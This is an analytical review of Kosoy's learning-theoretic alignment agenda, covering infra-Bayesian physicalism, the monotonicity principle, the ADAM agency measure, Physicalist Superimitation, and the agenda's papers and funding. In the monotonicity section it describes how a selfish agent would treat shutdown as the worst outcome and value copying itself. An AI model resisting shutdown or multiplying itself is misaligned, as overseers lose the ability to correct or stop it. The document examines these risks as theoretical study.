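Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy has since renamed formal computational realism, does not use bridge rules. Its hypotheses describe the whole universe, and the agent locates itself by working out which inputs the universe runs the agent's code on. Mu's hypothesis no longer gains weight from making Kappa's inputs easy to find.

This requires a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program. An agent can't run every program, so it is uncertain about their outputs as well as about physics. The possible outputs can be pictured as a set of answer sheets, each listing one possible output for every program. A physicalist hypothesis is an infra-Bayesian belief about which sheet is correct and what happens physically. Kosoy and Appel's *bridge transform* adds a third item, the set $\alpha$ of answer sheets that fit the physical history. If every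 sheet in $\alpha$ gives the same output for a program, the universe counts as running it.

In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Marcus Ogren (2025) explains this with 7 × 9. If two sheets in $\alpha$ had different values for the product, nobody could have computed it on a working calculator, worked it out mentally or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, because any of these would have left a physical trace of the answer.

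The transform admits a set $\alpha$ if the hypothesis still permits the result when the current answer sheet is swapped for any other sheet in $\alpha$ and the physical history is left unchanged. Suppose a program P outputs 0 or 1 and a machine prints the output on a page. If the page shows 1, $\alpha$ can't include a sheet on which P outputs 0, because the hypothesis doesn't permit that combination, so the universe runs P. If the page stays blank whatever P outputs, both sheets can be in $\alpha$, so the universe may not be running P.

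The test works only for imprecise beliefs. If the agent had a single probability distribution, with a 50% chance of each output, swapping one sheet for the other would change those chances and fail the test. Kosoy says that for ordinary Bayesian beliefs, the transform more or less implies that every program is always running.

Kosoy and Appel proved that the transform behaves sensibly when the sets of answer sheets and physical histories are finite. For example, applying it to its own results changes nothing. It also works with ambiguous evidence. If a lamp lights 90% of the time when P outputs 1 and 30% of the time when P outputs 0, the chance that the universe isn't running P is at most 40%. But they proved no regret bounds, and they gave what they called a tentative definition of how the agent should evaluate its own possible policies.

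The framework also lets agents value things other than their inputs. Goals can't refer directly to physical states, because one hypothesis may describe the world as atoms and another as quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel therefore define goals over computations. An agent that wants diamonds would value computations of the physics that defines diamonds, while a selfish agent would value runs of its own code on pleasant inputs. All physicalist agents have goals of the same mathematical type, which makes it easy to define when two of them want the same thing. This addresses Problem 3 as well as Problem 4, but it assumes that everything worth caring about is a computation, which many philosophers would dispute.

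### The monotonicity principle

The original bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. Even when the page is blank, $\alpha$ may contain just one sheet, which makes the swapping test trivial because there is no other sheet to swap in. Kosoy and Appel allowed this because a closer look at the world might reveal some tiny process that depends on P.

Combined with worst-case reasoning, it has the bizarre result that an agent can act on a wish for a computation to run, but not on a wish for it not to run. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*. For example, suppose P simulates someone suffering. An agent assigns a loss of 10 to P running, and can prevent this by an action that adds a loss of 1. Since P might be running whatever the agent does, the agent's worst-case loss is 10 if it does nothing and 11 if it acts, so it never takes the action.

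The principle makes death the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent, which is a bad property in an AI that people may want to switch off. Making more copies of itself is always good for such an agent, and under Kosoy and Appel's definition only the best-off copy counts. An agent that cared about humanity would have to consider a world of universal misery at least as good as an empty one.

Many people would prefer the empty world, and an AI limited to monotonic goals couldn't represent that preference. This flaw was especially serious because Kosoy's alignment method relies on the framework to represent what the user wants. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year after its publication, she called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework. She wrote that every solution she knew involved accepting a strange philosophical conclusion, and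 that she hadn't made much progress on the framework's open problems.

Kosoy and Appel had suggested several responses in 2021. They found it most plausible that humans aren't perfect physicalists, since there was no evolutionary pressure to make them so. Another response was that nobody can be certain what follows death, so someone who prefers death to misery may doubt that death is the end. They also mentioned a simple technical fix, which was to keep only the largest admissible sets $\alpha$, so that the agent believes a program is running only when the evidence requires it. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

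### The 2025 repair

The repair Ogren presented in April 2025 is a more careful version of the simple fix. Kosoy supplied the mathematics. The new *conservative bridge transform* starts from the largest admissible sets and adds back what is needed to keep the beliefs consistent. When the page is blank regardless of what P outputs, the agent now concludes that the universe isn't running P. Preventing the simulated suffering therefore reduces the agent's loss from 10 to 1, so the agent prevents it. Ogren proves that the transform can produce every consistent belief about which programs are running, including the belief that some aren't.

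The conservative transform loses a property that Kosoy and Appel had considered important, which is that new information should only rule out possibilities. Under the transform, new information can also add them. If the page is blank and the agent has no idea what P outputs, it concludes that P definitely isn't running. If the agent's beliefs included the fact that P outputs 1, it would conclude that P *is* running, because the theory doesn't allow anyone to know an output that nothing has computed. Learning the output therefore adds a possibility that the agent had excluded. Ogren notes in a footnote that the transform turns complete ignorance into a confident claim that computations and physics are unconnected.

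Physicalist agents don't yet have a learning theory, so nobody knows whether this damages learning, as Kosoy and Appel feared. Ogren calls the missing theory the biggest hole left in the framework and lists even the definition of regret for such agents as future work. Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning in which the agent learns facts about computations instead of facts about the physical universe, where traps interfere. The repair is a theorem about what agents can value, but it doesn't show whether they would achieve it.

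### Rewards the agent cannot see

Kosoy has another answer to Problem 3 that doesn't require physicalism. In her theory of *hidden rewards*, the designer specifies a partial model of the world, including things the agent may never observe, and assigns rewards to the states of that model. Each of the agent's hypotheses includes a translation from its own states to those of the designer's model.

Learning is harder in this setting, even without traps. Suppose an agent chooses each day between two malaria drugs and wants to cure as many patients as possible, but never learns what happens to them. It can switch drugs at any time, so no mistake is irreversible, but it will never find out which drug works. For worlds without a changing state, the theory of partial monitoring classifies the possible regret bounds, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes extending it to worlds whose state changes.

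The designer's model should also let the agent expect any possible observations, since a choice about values shouldn't restrict beliefs about facts. In 2023 Kosoy didn't know whether a finite model could do this and still allow learnable goals that go beyond what the agent observes. She later found a way to construct many such models. By early 2025 Gergely Szűcs, who had used infra-Bayesian physicalism to interpret quantum mechanics, was developing the theory.

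### Measuring agency

An AI that is supposed to adopt its user's goals first has to recognise the user as an agent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a measure of intelligence, roughly the reward a policy earns on average over all computable worlds. It takes the reward as given, however, and its results can change drastically with the choice of programming language. Kosoy's alternative, the *algorithmic descriptive agency measure* (ADAM), looks for the goal that best explains a policy. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

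$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'\,:\,\mathbb{E}_{M,\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}[U]}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\Big).$$

The $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. $U$ is a possible utility function, and $M$ is a programming language that determines the agent's prior by setting which hypotheses are short. The first term is the length of the simplest policy that achieves $U$ at least as well as $\pi$ does, so it is large when $\pi$'s success is difficult to match. The second term penalises goals and priors that are complicated to state.

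Suppose the shortest program for a chess player takes 10,000 bits, and no program shorter than 9,000 bits plays as well. If the goal of winning at chess and a suitable prior take 2,000 bits to state, the player's score is at least 9,000 − 2,000 = 7,000. We could also assign the player the goal of making exactly the moves it makes. Only the player's own policy achieves this, so the first term rises to 10,000, but the goal also takes about 10,000 bits to state, and the result is roughly zero. A rock scores no higher than roughly zero under any goal, because its policy of doing nothing has a very short description.

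*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four properties that are easy to check, each up to a constant where bits are concerned:

- AIXI has an infinite score.
- A computable policy's score can't exceed the length of its shortest description, so Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits that contribute to the policy's agency.
- There are computable policies with arbitrarily high scores in which nearly every bit contributes.
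- Changing the programming language used to measure description length changes the score by at most a constant.

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she knew little else about the measure. She conjectured that random policies score low on average. That would be reassuring, because a random policy shouldn't count as an agent even though a random string of bits is complicated. She left open whether two similar formulas are equivalent to the measure's formula. The measure also still underrates short programs that plan well when they have enough time, because of the cap on the score.

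### The conjecture that failed

ADAM also suggests how to infer a policy's goal, which is to choose the utility function that gives the highest score. This is useful only if the answer is nearly unique. Kosoy therefore considered the ideal case, in which the prior is known and the policy is perfectly optimal, and conjectured that any two computable utility functions with the same optimal policy must be *locally equivalent*. This means that near every possible history they differ only in scale and starting point,

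$$U_1=\alpha U_2+\beta,\qquad \alpha>0.$$

No method could do much better, because changing a utility function's scale or starting point never affects an agent's choices.

The objection about situations the agent never enters refuted this conjecture, and Kosoy suggested four repairs:

- Make utility depend only on observations.
- Use a special class of reward functions based on what the agent can go on to achieve.
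- Compare the utility functions only in situations the agent actually reaches.
- Require the policy to be optimal even in situations it never reaches.

Another reader showed that the first repair fails by constructing two utility functions, $1-2^{-k}$ and $1-3^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of times the first of two possible observations occurs before the other appears. Both functions increase with $k$, and under a suitable prior the best policy for both is always to take the action that tends to produce the first observation. But they aren't locally equivalent. Each time $k$ increases by 1, the gap between utility and its maximum of 1 halves under one function and falls by two thirds under the other, so no constant factor converts one gap into the other.

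The optimal policy in this counterexample is extremely simple, so its ADAM score is low. The reader suspected that the problem would persist for highly agentic policies, but couldn't easily construct an example. Kosoy added a note to the article that the conjecture was false and that "other versions might be true", without choosing one.

The third repair seems easiest to prove, but Kosoy warned that it might not be enough for her alignment method. An AI that pursues the user's goals better than the user can will create situations the user could never have reached, where the user's behaviour reveals least about what they want.

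### Physicalist Superimitation, step by step

The alignment method, which Kosoy now calls Computational Superimitation, combines these pieces. Its core is *superimitation*, in which one agent receives another's policy and pursues the same goals much more effectively. Most research on inferring goals from behaviour aims only to match the person's performance, or to improve on it slightly by removing noise.

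Kosoy points out that an AI can infer the goal exactly only if the original agent is already optimal, which leaves nothing to improve. If the original agent is imperfect, errors in the inferred goal may outweigh the AI's better planning. The AI therefore needs some other advantage. It could have more sensors and actuators, but Kosoy finds this disappointing because the AI would not be any better at thinking. She prefers to give it faster hardware, so that it can run computations that the user couldn't.

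The full method starts with a prior over hypotheses about the universe. For each hypothesis, the AI carries out the first three steps below, and the fourth combines the results.

1. *Detect the agents.* The bridge transform determines which computations the universe runs, and ADAM determines which of them are agents. This is meant to avoid having to decide whether a person's outputs are muscle movements or nerve signals. It should also provide the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise.
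2. *Identify the user.* The AI might start in a room with one person, who sees everything it outputs while it watches them through a camera. Each would quickly affect the other, and Kosoy proposes to recognise the user by this tight causal loop. If a hypothesis contains no user or more than one, the AI discards it.
3. *Infer the user's utility function.* The AI uses only the user as they were before it began to influence them. It therefore has no reason to change the user into someone who is easier to satisfy.
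4. *Choose a policy.* The AI chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, judging the outcome in each hypothesis by that hypothesis's user.

Kosoy thinks the last step is probably too simple. She suggests the AI should also infer the possible users' beliefs and then find a policy by simulating a bargain between those users, using the result of step 4 if they fail to agree. The method assumes a single user, and she leaves groups "as an exercise to the reader", though many people have a stake in what a powerful AI does.

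| Step | Definition | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Determine which computations run | Yes, in two versions | Yes, for finite sets |
| Decide which computations are agents | ADAM, as a toy model | Only easy properties |
| Identify the user | No, only a description of the causal loop | No |
| Infer the user's utility function | A candidate, the function that maximises the ADAM score | No, and the uniqueness conjecture is false as stated |
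| Choose the policy | Stated informally | No |

Even with a complete definition of what the AI should optimise, researchers would still need a feasible algorithm for optimising it. Kosoy expects to know the details of such an algorithm only after much more progress on the foundations.

It is also unclear how the AI should model the user. If people are physicalist agents, the AI can be one too. If they aren't, the AI could be a new kind of agent that looks at the world from the user's privileged point of view, but Kosoy has only an early sketch of this. Alternatively, a physicalist AI could translate the user's goals into its own terms. In 2023, that translation would have ignored any wish that some computation should not run. The 2025 repair appears to remove this problem, but researchers would still have to choose among these options.

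### The conjecture behind the safety argument

Because Kosoy's standard of alignment relies on the user's own beliefs, the AI must share the user's starting beliefs as well as their goals. Otherwise it might pursue the right goal while believing it is in a simulation run by Mu.

The argument that it will share those beliefs depends on the *Physicalist Agreement Conjecture*, according to which two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will form similar beliefs.

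Agents like AIXI don't have this property. Suppose Alice is much more powerful than Bob. Someone who wanted to manipulate events would have more reason to simulate Alice's inputs than Bob's, so Alice would give more weight to being in a simulation. But if Alice observes Bob closely, a convincing simulation of her surroundings has to include a simulation of Bob. If Bob is a physicalist agent, he counts that simulation as himself and gives the possibility as much weight as she does. If Alice is the AI and Bob is the user, the two should therefore agree.

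This argument is clever but far from a proof. The framework generally has no rule for updating beliefs, so the agents' later beliefs are unclear. A crude simulation of Bob might deceive Alice without being detailed enough for Bob to recognise as himself. Kosoy replies that if the AI can't tell the difference, the simulation may have to be fairly detailed, and that the agent detector could also accept crude ones. The user may not be a physicalist, in which case the conjecture doesn't apply. And the designers can only approximate the user's prior, which could matter a great deal if a wrong belief leads the AI into a trap.

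The conjecture would prevent the AI from believing in a simulation that the user would dismiss, but the AI and the user could still agree and both be wrong.

### Do humans have a utility function?

Kosoy's further reply to critics who say that humans have no utility function is that the question of alignment presupposes values. When people call an AI "safe" or "good", or ask which design they should choose, they already treat themselves as agents with more or less definite goals. She compares these goals to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

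She admits that a person may be better described as several agents, or as someone whose preferences change over time. She would extend the theory if the simple model proved inadequate, though she suspects that several agents within one person might cooperate well enough to count as one.

Her reply does show that critics can't reject the idea of human values altogether and still ask for aligned AI. But the method needs much more than rough values, because it relies on a single utility function that stays accurate when a very capable AI pushes the world far from anything the user has experienced. Astronomers can ignore the fuzziness of the sun's edge because nothing is searching for the places where it matters most, whereas a powerful optimiser might well find the places where an approximate utility function is wrong.

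Kosoy would prefer to settle the dispute by developing the theory and comparing it with cognitive science, but the theory isn't ready for that yet. The conservative bridge transform of April 2025 is the main formal advance on this part of the agenda since 2023. Kosoy's later papers are about learning theory, in line with her stated priorities, so the alignment method remains at the informal stage of her plan.

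### Verdicts

| Target | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of which computations a universe runs | Partly proved | The original transform imposes monotonicity, and the conservative one can add possibilities when information increases |
| Physicalist goals that can count a running computation as bad | Proved | The conservative bridge transform |
| Regret bounds for physicalist agents | Not begun | Regret for such agents still lacks a definition |
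| Learning guarantees for goals about unobserved things | Partly proved | Guarantees exist for a related class of rewards, but hidden rewards have no general theory |
| A measure of agency | Partly proved | ADAM has four easy properties but underrates short programs that plan well |
| Uniqueness of the inferred utility function | Refuted | Counterexamples to the 2023 conjecture and to one of its repairs |
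| A corrected uniqueness theorem | Conjectured | Kosoy has suggested repairs without settling on a statement |
| Identifying the user by a causal loop | Conjectured | Informal description only |
| The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture | Conjectured | Informal argument, with no precise statement |
| A proof that Physicalist Superimitation is aligned | Conjectured | Depends on most of the targets above |

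## Papers, people and money

Very few people work on the agenda, so the alignment method has had to wait while Kosoy worked on learning theory. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she asked donors to pay for a third researcher at her research group, CORAL, which then consisted of herself and Appel.

### What they have published

The table lists the agenda's main research works from 2019 to 2026, excluding teaching material such as Gelb's introduction to infra-Bayesianism. Preprints are papers that authors post online themselves. Forum posts can contain full proofs, but no referee checks them before they appear.

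| Date | Work | Authors | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* | Kosoy | Preprint |
| 2020 | The infra-Bayesianism sequence | Appel and Kosoy | Forum posts |
| November 2021 | *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* | Kosoy and Appel | Forum posts |
| April 2023 | *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* | Kosoy | Forum post |
| 2024 | Physicalist interpretation of quantum mechanics | Szűcs | Forum post |
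| 2024 | Results on string machines | Cataltepe and Kosoy | Forum post |
| May 2024 | *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | Kosoy | Master's thesis, posted as a preprint |
| 2024 | *Infra-Bayesian Haggling* | Gabor | Forum post |
| April 2025 | *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* | Appel and Kosoy | Peer-reviewed conference paper (COLT 2025) |
| April 2025 | *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* | Ogren | Forum post |
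| June 2025 | *Ambiguous online learning* | Kosoy | Preprint, then peer-reviewed conference paper (COLT 2026) |
| March 2026 | *Stringological sequence prediction I* | Kosoy | Preprint |
| May 2026 | First infra-Bayesian agent that learns from rewards | Aryal and colleagues | Workshop paper |
| July 2026 | *Stringological sequence prediction II* | Kosoy | Preprint |
| September 2026 | *Stringological sequence prediction III* | Kosoy | Preprint |

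Kosoy and Appel have written seven formal papers, counting the thesis, six by Kosoy alone and one by both. One paper dates from 2019, one from 2024, two from 2025 and three from the first nine months of 2026. Two have appeared at COLT, where the referees had no stake in the agenda.

Work on the agenda continued during the four years without a formal paper. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* came out as three posts on one day in 2021. Their estimated reading time on LessWrong is 88 minutes, including 46 minutes for the two posts of proofs. A university mathematician would probably have turned this into at least one journal article. Counting only papers therefore misses much of the agenda's best-known work, but few outsiders with the right training have had a professional reason to check it.

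Kosoy's return to university probably explains part of the change. She wrote the 2024 paper for her master's degree and is now a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion. Universities expect doctoral students to publish, and the agenda is her thesis topic.

Papers also suit this material better than a general forum does. In May 2024, Kosoy announced her thesis on LessWrong, eight days after asking there which skincare products have good evidence behind them. In a saved copy of her list of posts, the thesis announcement had 40 points and five comments, while the skincare question had 120 points and 48 comments. Her 2022 advertisement for someone to help explain infra-Bayesianism had 129 points, and *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* had 114. Votes measure interest rather than quality, but they suggest that many readers wanted to understand the theory and few could engage with the mathematics.

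Nearly all of this work depends on Kosoy. Kosoy or Appel wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 15 works in the table. Of the other four, Gabor's expands a draft by Kosoy, and Ogren's presents mathematics that Kosoy supplied. Ogren is Kosoy's spouse, as she mentions in the acknowledgements of the first *Stringological* paper, so his contribution isn't evidence that the agenda has attracted strangers. The remaining two are by Szűcs, who applied Kosoy and Appel's framework to physics, and the SPAR team, who implemented their theory. If Kosoy stopped working, it's hard to see who would continue most of this research.

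### AI as a co-worker

The three *Stringological* papers came out within about six months, and AI helped with at least two of them. For the first, Kosoy used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. For the third, she used several versions of Claude and ChatGPT, but mostly Claude Fable 5. She says she created the core mathematics with minimal AI assistance. The acknowledgements in the second paper don't mention AI.

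The models wrote up her notes, much as Appel had written up her ideas in the infra-Bayesianism sequence. This greatly helps a small group that has more ideas than time to write them up.

It also makes output harder to interpret. Three papers in six months would once have suggested that a group had grown or made a breakthrough, but now they may partly reflect that papers take less work to write. Kosoy still has to check every proof, and other people seem to have done less of the checking as the series went on. The acknowledgements in the first paper list four people who read drafts, found errors and made suggestions. Those in the second list one person who reviewed a draft and another who advised on style, and those in the third list only funders. None of this implies the theorems are wrong, but the third paper would benefit most from an outside referee.

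### The search for researchers

Kosoy has tried many ways of bringing people into the agenda. Her list of posts includes these:

- **March 2022:** a job helping to communicate infra-Bayesianism.
- **April 2022:** a job for a mathematician.
- **September 2022:** a prize and a "fast track" into alignment research at ALTER, the Israeli non-profit.
- **October 2023:** a track in the theory of agents at MATS, the research training programme.
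- **November 2023:** a reading list for people who want to learn the background.
- **October 2024:** video lectures on the agenda.
- **February 2025:** a post to gauge interest in a mentorship programme.

She has since marked the two jobs, the prize, the MATS track and the mentorship post as closed. Judging by their titles, none of her posts up to April 2025 announces a prize winner, though ALTER may have named one elsewhere.

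Mentoring has produced at least two of the works in the table. Gabor wrote *Infra-Bayesian Haggling* as a MATS scholar, and Cataltepe worked on string machines under Kosoy's supervision. Each wrote one post. When Kosoy asked for money for a third researcher, CORAL included neither of them, nor Szűcs, who was developing the theory of hidden rewards in early 2025. Mentoring had not enlarged the agenda's main research group by then, though all three may still work on the agenda elsewhere.

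The record supports Kosoy's claim, made in a 2023 reply to Soares, that people could work on the agenda's problems in parallel. Gabor studied groups of agents, Cataltepe studied a language for hypotheses, Szűcs studied physics, and Kosoy and Appel proved regret bounds, all without having to wait for the others to finish.

It gives less reason to think that newcomers can solve those problems quickly. Gabor's claims about cooperation are still conjectures, and Cataltepe and Kosoy describe their own results as elementary. The strongest theorems all come from Kosoy and Appel, who had years of practice. This isn't surprising, because a newcomer has to learn mainstream learning theory and a lot of unusual mathematics, much of it in forum posts with obsolete notation. After a few months of mentoring, a newcomer may be able to pose a good conjecture but often can't prove it yet.

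These numbers are too small to refute the claim. A fair test would need perhaps ten capable people working on the agenda full time for several years, and nobody has tried that. Kosoy also never said that suitable people were easy to find, and in early 2025 she still didn't have enough of them.

In the funding request, Kosoy named CORAL's three main areas: compositional learning, metacognitive agents and groups of agents. Her 2026 papers all belong to the first. The second still has no theorem, and the most developed proposal in the third is still Gabor's. With two people for three areas, at least one area is likely to make no progress at any given time, and a third researcher could have worked on it.

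She wanted to fund a researcher for about a year, including employment costs, overheads and travel to conferences. She planned to find the person, train them and write papers with them. She listed three ways this could fail: CORAL might not find anyone suitable, the person it hired might not be skilled enough, or the research direction might not work. Training would also take up some of Kosoy's time, so the group might have produced less at first.

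### Where the money came from

MIRI was the first institution to support Kosoy. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on long-term risks, also supported her. Both gave money to her personally rather than to CORAL.

In her request, which is undated, Kosoy said that she and Appel had spent about $400,000 in the past year. Besides MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, the money came from three sources:

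- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants to donors
- a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and the winner decides where the whole pool goes

The $400,000 is about $200,000 per researcher, including overheads. That is very little for the programme's large aims, but not especially small for two mathematicians. Having five sources of funding also protected the group from losing all its money at once, although it presumably meant more applications and reports.

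The money is hard to trace because some of the organisations' names overlap. CORAL has an address in Delaware and receives SFF grants through Ashgro, an American charity. The Israeli ALTER has its own, broader budget. A donation site also lists an *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, which supports researchers working on the agenda and has the same acronym as the Israeli organisation but a different full name. Anyone who adds up every grant to "ALTER" could therefore include money for unrelated work or treat two projects as one.

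### What SFF's figures mean

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) is the best public evidence of how a funder ranked CORAL against other groups. Twelve evaluators advised Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on how to give away his money. Six worked on a main track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track. They recommended $34.33 million in total, including $140,000 (about 0.4%) for CORAL.

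The next table compares CORAL with ALTER and four other researchers or small groups working on the theory of agents. The "average" column shows money from a simulated recommender that SFF made by averaging the judgements of all twelve people. None of the six received money from the fairness track.

| Recipient | Main track | Freedom track | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
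| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
| ALTER | $0 | $82,000 | $0 | $82,000 |

CORAL's two researchers got $140,000, compared with a combined $488,000 for Wentworth and Lorell, who often work together. Of the other 87 awards in the round, 61 were larger than CORAL's, and the median was about $240,000. At the rate of spending Kosoy reported, $140,000 would last about four months.

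But the amounts aren't marks for quality, because of how SFF calculates them:

1. Each recommender says how useful extra money would be to each applicant at different levels of funding.
2. They discuss the applications and change their figures.
3. Tallinn says how useful he thinks it would be to follow each recommender's advice.
4. Software turns all this into grants, and Tallinn makes any final adjustments.

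A small grant can reflect either a high or a low opinion of the research. A recommender who thinks very highly of a group but believes it can't make good use of more than $100,000 will give it about that much, and might give more to a less impressive group that could hire five people. CORAL also had several other funders, which may have made SFF's money seem less urgent.

CORAL received money from two tracks and from the average, so its support didn't come from a single enthusiast. ALTER's support came entirely from the freedom track. ALTER had received $60,000 before the round ended, and the remaining $22,000 was a promise to match other people's donations. CORAL had received $50,000 early, and the other $90,000 had no matching condition.

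SFF publishes the totals for each track, but not each person's figures or reasons. Soares was one of the six people on the main track. He had doubted that programmes like Kosoy's could absorb more researchers, and his figures might have shown whether he thought CORAL was an exception. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was one of the three people on the freedom track, which gave CORAL the most, but the published figures don't show how much of that was due to him.

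A second list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), estimates how the same recommenders would have allocated more money. With an extra $5 million, they would have given ALTER another $10,000, and with an extra $15 million, another $260,000. CORAL doesn't appear to be on the list. SFF left out additions that were below both $100,000 and 10% of what the applicant asked for, so CORAL may already have received close to the most the recommenders thought it could use.

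That would be a discouraging sign for a group that wanted to grow, but the evidence is weak. The Eisenstat programme also appears to be missing, although it got the largest award in the table. Both groups may have received most of what they asked for.

### The request that raised nothing

Kosoy posted her request for a third researcher on Manifund, a website where donors choose which proposed projects to support. Manifund lists the request as not funded, with $0 raised, and nobody commented on it.

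A failed request on Manifund is much weaker evidence against a project than a rejection by a panel. Donors there have no duty to read every proposal, and a technical project can fail because nobody with money feels able to judge it. Established funders were also already paying for CORAL's existing work. Still, Kosoy's main answer to the agenda's slow progress was to recruit more people, and she raised no money through this request to add even one.

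### New funders in 2026

All three 2026 papers acknowledge other support for CORAL's work, from ARIA, Survival and Flourishing Corp and Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The first also acknowledges support from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. None gives amounts.

Coefficient Giving and AISI weren't among the funders Kosoy named on Manifund. Both can afford to consult specialists, so their support is a better sign than a small donor's would be. But an acknowledgement doesn't show whether a funder paid for a large programme or a few months of work, or whether it expected the agenda to succeed. A funder may reasonably back a project with a small chance of success if the result would be valuable enough.

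Kosoy doesn't say which AISI programme supported the first paper. It may have been the Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI set up in 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applicants applied in the first round. AISI assessed every proposal for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals and chose 60, fewer than 8% of the applicants. If Kosoy's money came from this fund, the review would be the most demanding that any of her known funders has described.

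The Alignment Project's grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. A £1 million grant would have paid for about three years of CORAL's work at its earlier rate of spending. When AISI announced the 60 winners, it planned to open another round in the summer. AISI now writes on the project's website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

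### The reasons one funder has published

AISI has also explained why it finds some of the agenda's problems worth solving. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of its list of research priorities, cites Kosoy's work on several problems:

- **A practical form of Occam's razor.** This is Kosoy's frugal universal prior, and AISI mentions string machines and polytope decision processes as possible starting points.
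- **Traps.** An algorithm would keep regret low when some mistakes are irreversible and the true world may be outside its hypothesis class. AISI suggests password games as the standard test.
- **Hidden rewards.** Researchers would establish when an AI can learn goals about things it never observes, such as suffering or biodiversity.
- **Several possible answers.** They would extend *Ambiguous online learning* to neural networks and test whether its measure of difficulty predicts resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training.
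- **Groups of agents.** They would prove that learners, such as infra-Bayesian ones, settle into stable behaviour even when their opponents change every round.
- **Agents within agents.** They would use Kosoy's ideas about identical copies to detect when two parts of one neural network start to treat each other as separate agents.

AISI's clearest reason, given under the first problem, is that it wants guarantees for agents that can run on the most powerful hardware, so that proofs apply to real systems "rather than to theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors". Kosoy wants the same guarantees, and her 2026 papers are the first serious attempt to provide them.

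The list is better evidence that the problems matter than that CORAL is solving them. These problems are a small part of AISI's page, which lists dozens of others, many about how neural networks behave during training. AISI also seems to have listed promising questions without checking all of them closely. The example with actions A and B shows that the problem about traps can't be solved as AISI states it, so researchers would have to add an assumption, such as access to an adviser.

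AISI's interests also differ from Kosoy's. It wants researchers to test some of her ideas on neural networks, while she has mostly left the theory of neural networks to others. These experiments might be the quickest way to find out whether her theory is useful for understanding current AI, but CORAL would probably have to hire people who understand both her mathematics and deep learning to run them.

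## What outside reviewers have concluded

Most funders don't publish their reasons, so the best outside evidence comes from people who have written about the agenda. Few have, because the mathematics takes months to learn. In early 2023 a mathematician whom Kosoy was mentoring reported Kosoy's view that only three people in the world fully understood the infra-Bayesianism sequence, and a commenter took two of them to be Kosoy and Appel.

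### A critic who had studied the theory

On 28 February 2023, at the end of a three-and-a-half-month MATS fellowship, the same mathematician published a long and mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism. He had spent about three months on the theory and wrote that he was nowhere near understanding it in detail. He wasn't fully independent, since Kosoy had been answering his questions throughout, but he probably knew the material better than any other critic.

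His first doubt was whether a theory of ideal agents would help with real ones. He used chess to explain the case for such a theory. Nobody can predict Garry Kasparov's moves from his neurons, or the chess program AlphaZero's from its neural network. But both approximate perfect play, and a perfect player never falls for scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate, so neither will they. In the same way, people might be able to use theorems about an ideal agent to learn something about a powerful AI whose workings nobody understands.

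He accepted this in principle, but he expected the first dangerous AIs to be too far from any ideal for it to matter. He imagined them as roughly as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller combined, with the ability to copy themselves. Napoleon approximated an ideal agent only in the weak sense that he had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. Knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decision-making would not have helped British generals predict his movements or his schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful.

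Kosoy replied that "inscrutable" describes people's present ignorance of neural networks, not a permanent property of the networks. She also pointed out that very different algorithms can satisfy the same guarantee. Any algorithm with low regret is close to Bayes-optimal in the long run, however messy its internals. She thinks it very likely that transformers, the networks behind current language models, have low regret for some natural prior. If so, theorems about ideal agents would apply to them approximately.

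This is a good answer to the claim that a messy mind can't be close to an ideal one, but it leaves two gaps. Someone would have to find the prior and show how quickly the network approaches the ideal, which Kosoy herself calls difficult. Being close on average also may not be enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an average loss of 0.001 per decision over a million decisions allows a thousand complete failures.

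The critic also doubted that people would build the first transformative AI on principles they understood. He could imagine something else replacing deep learning, but he would have been "profoundly surprised" if the replacement were easy to understand. Kosoy answered that no law of nature prevents a future method from having better foundations. That is true, but it doesn't make such a method likely to arrive first. She has written elsewhere that she doesn't usually consider building a safer language-model agent a viable route to aligned AI, and that people need a complete theory of agents before they can be confident about which routes are promising.

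### Too few theorems

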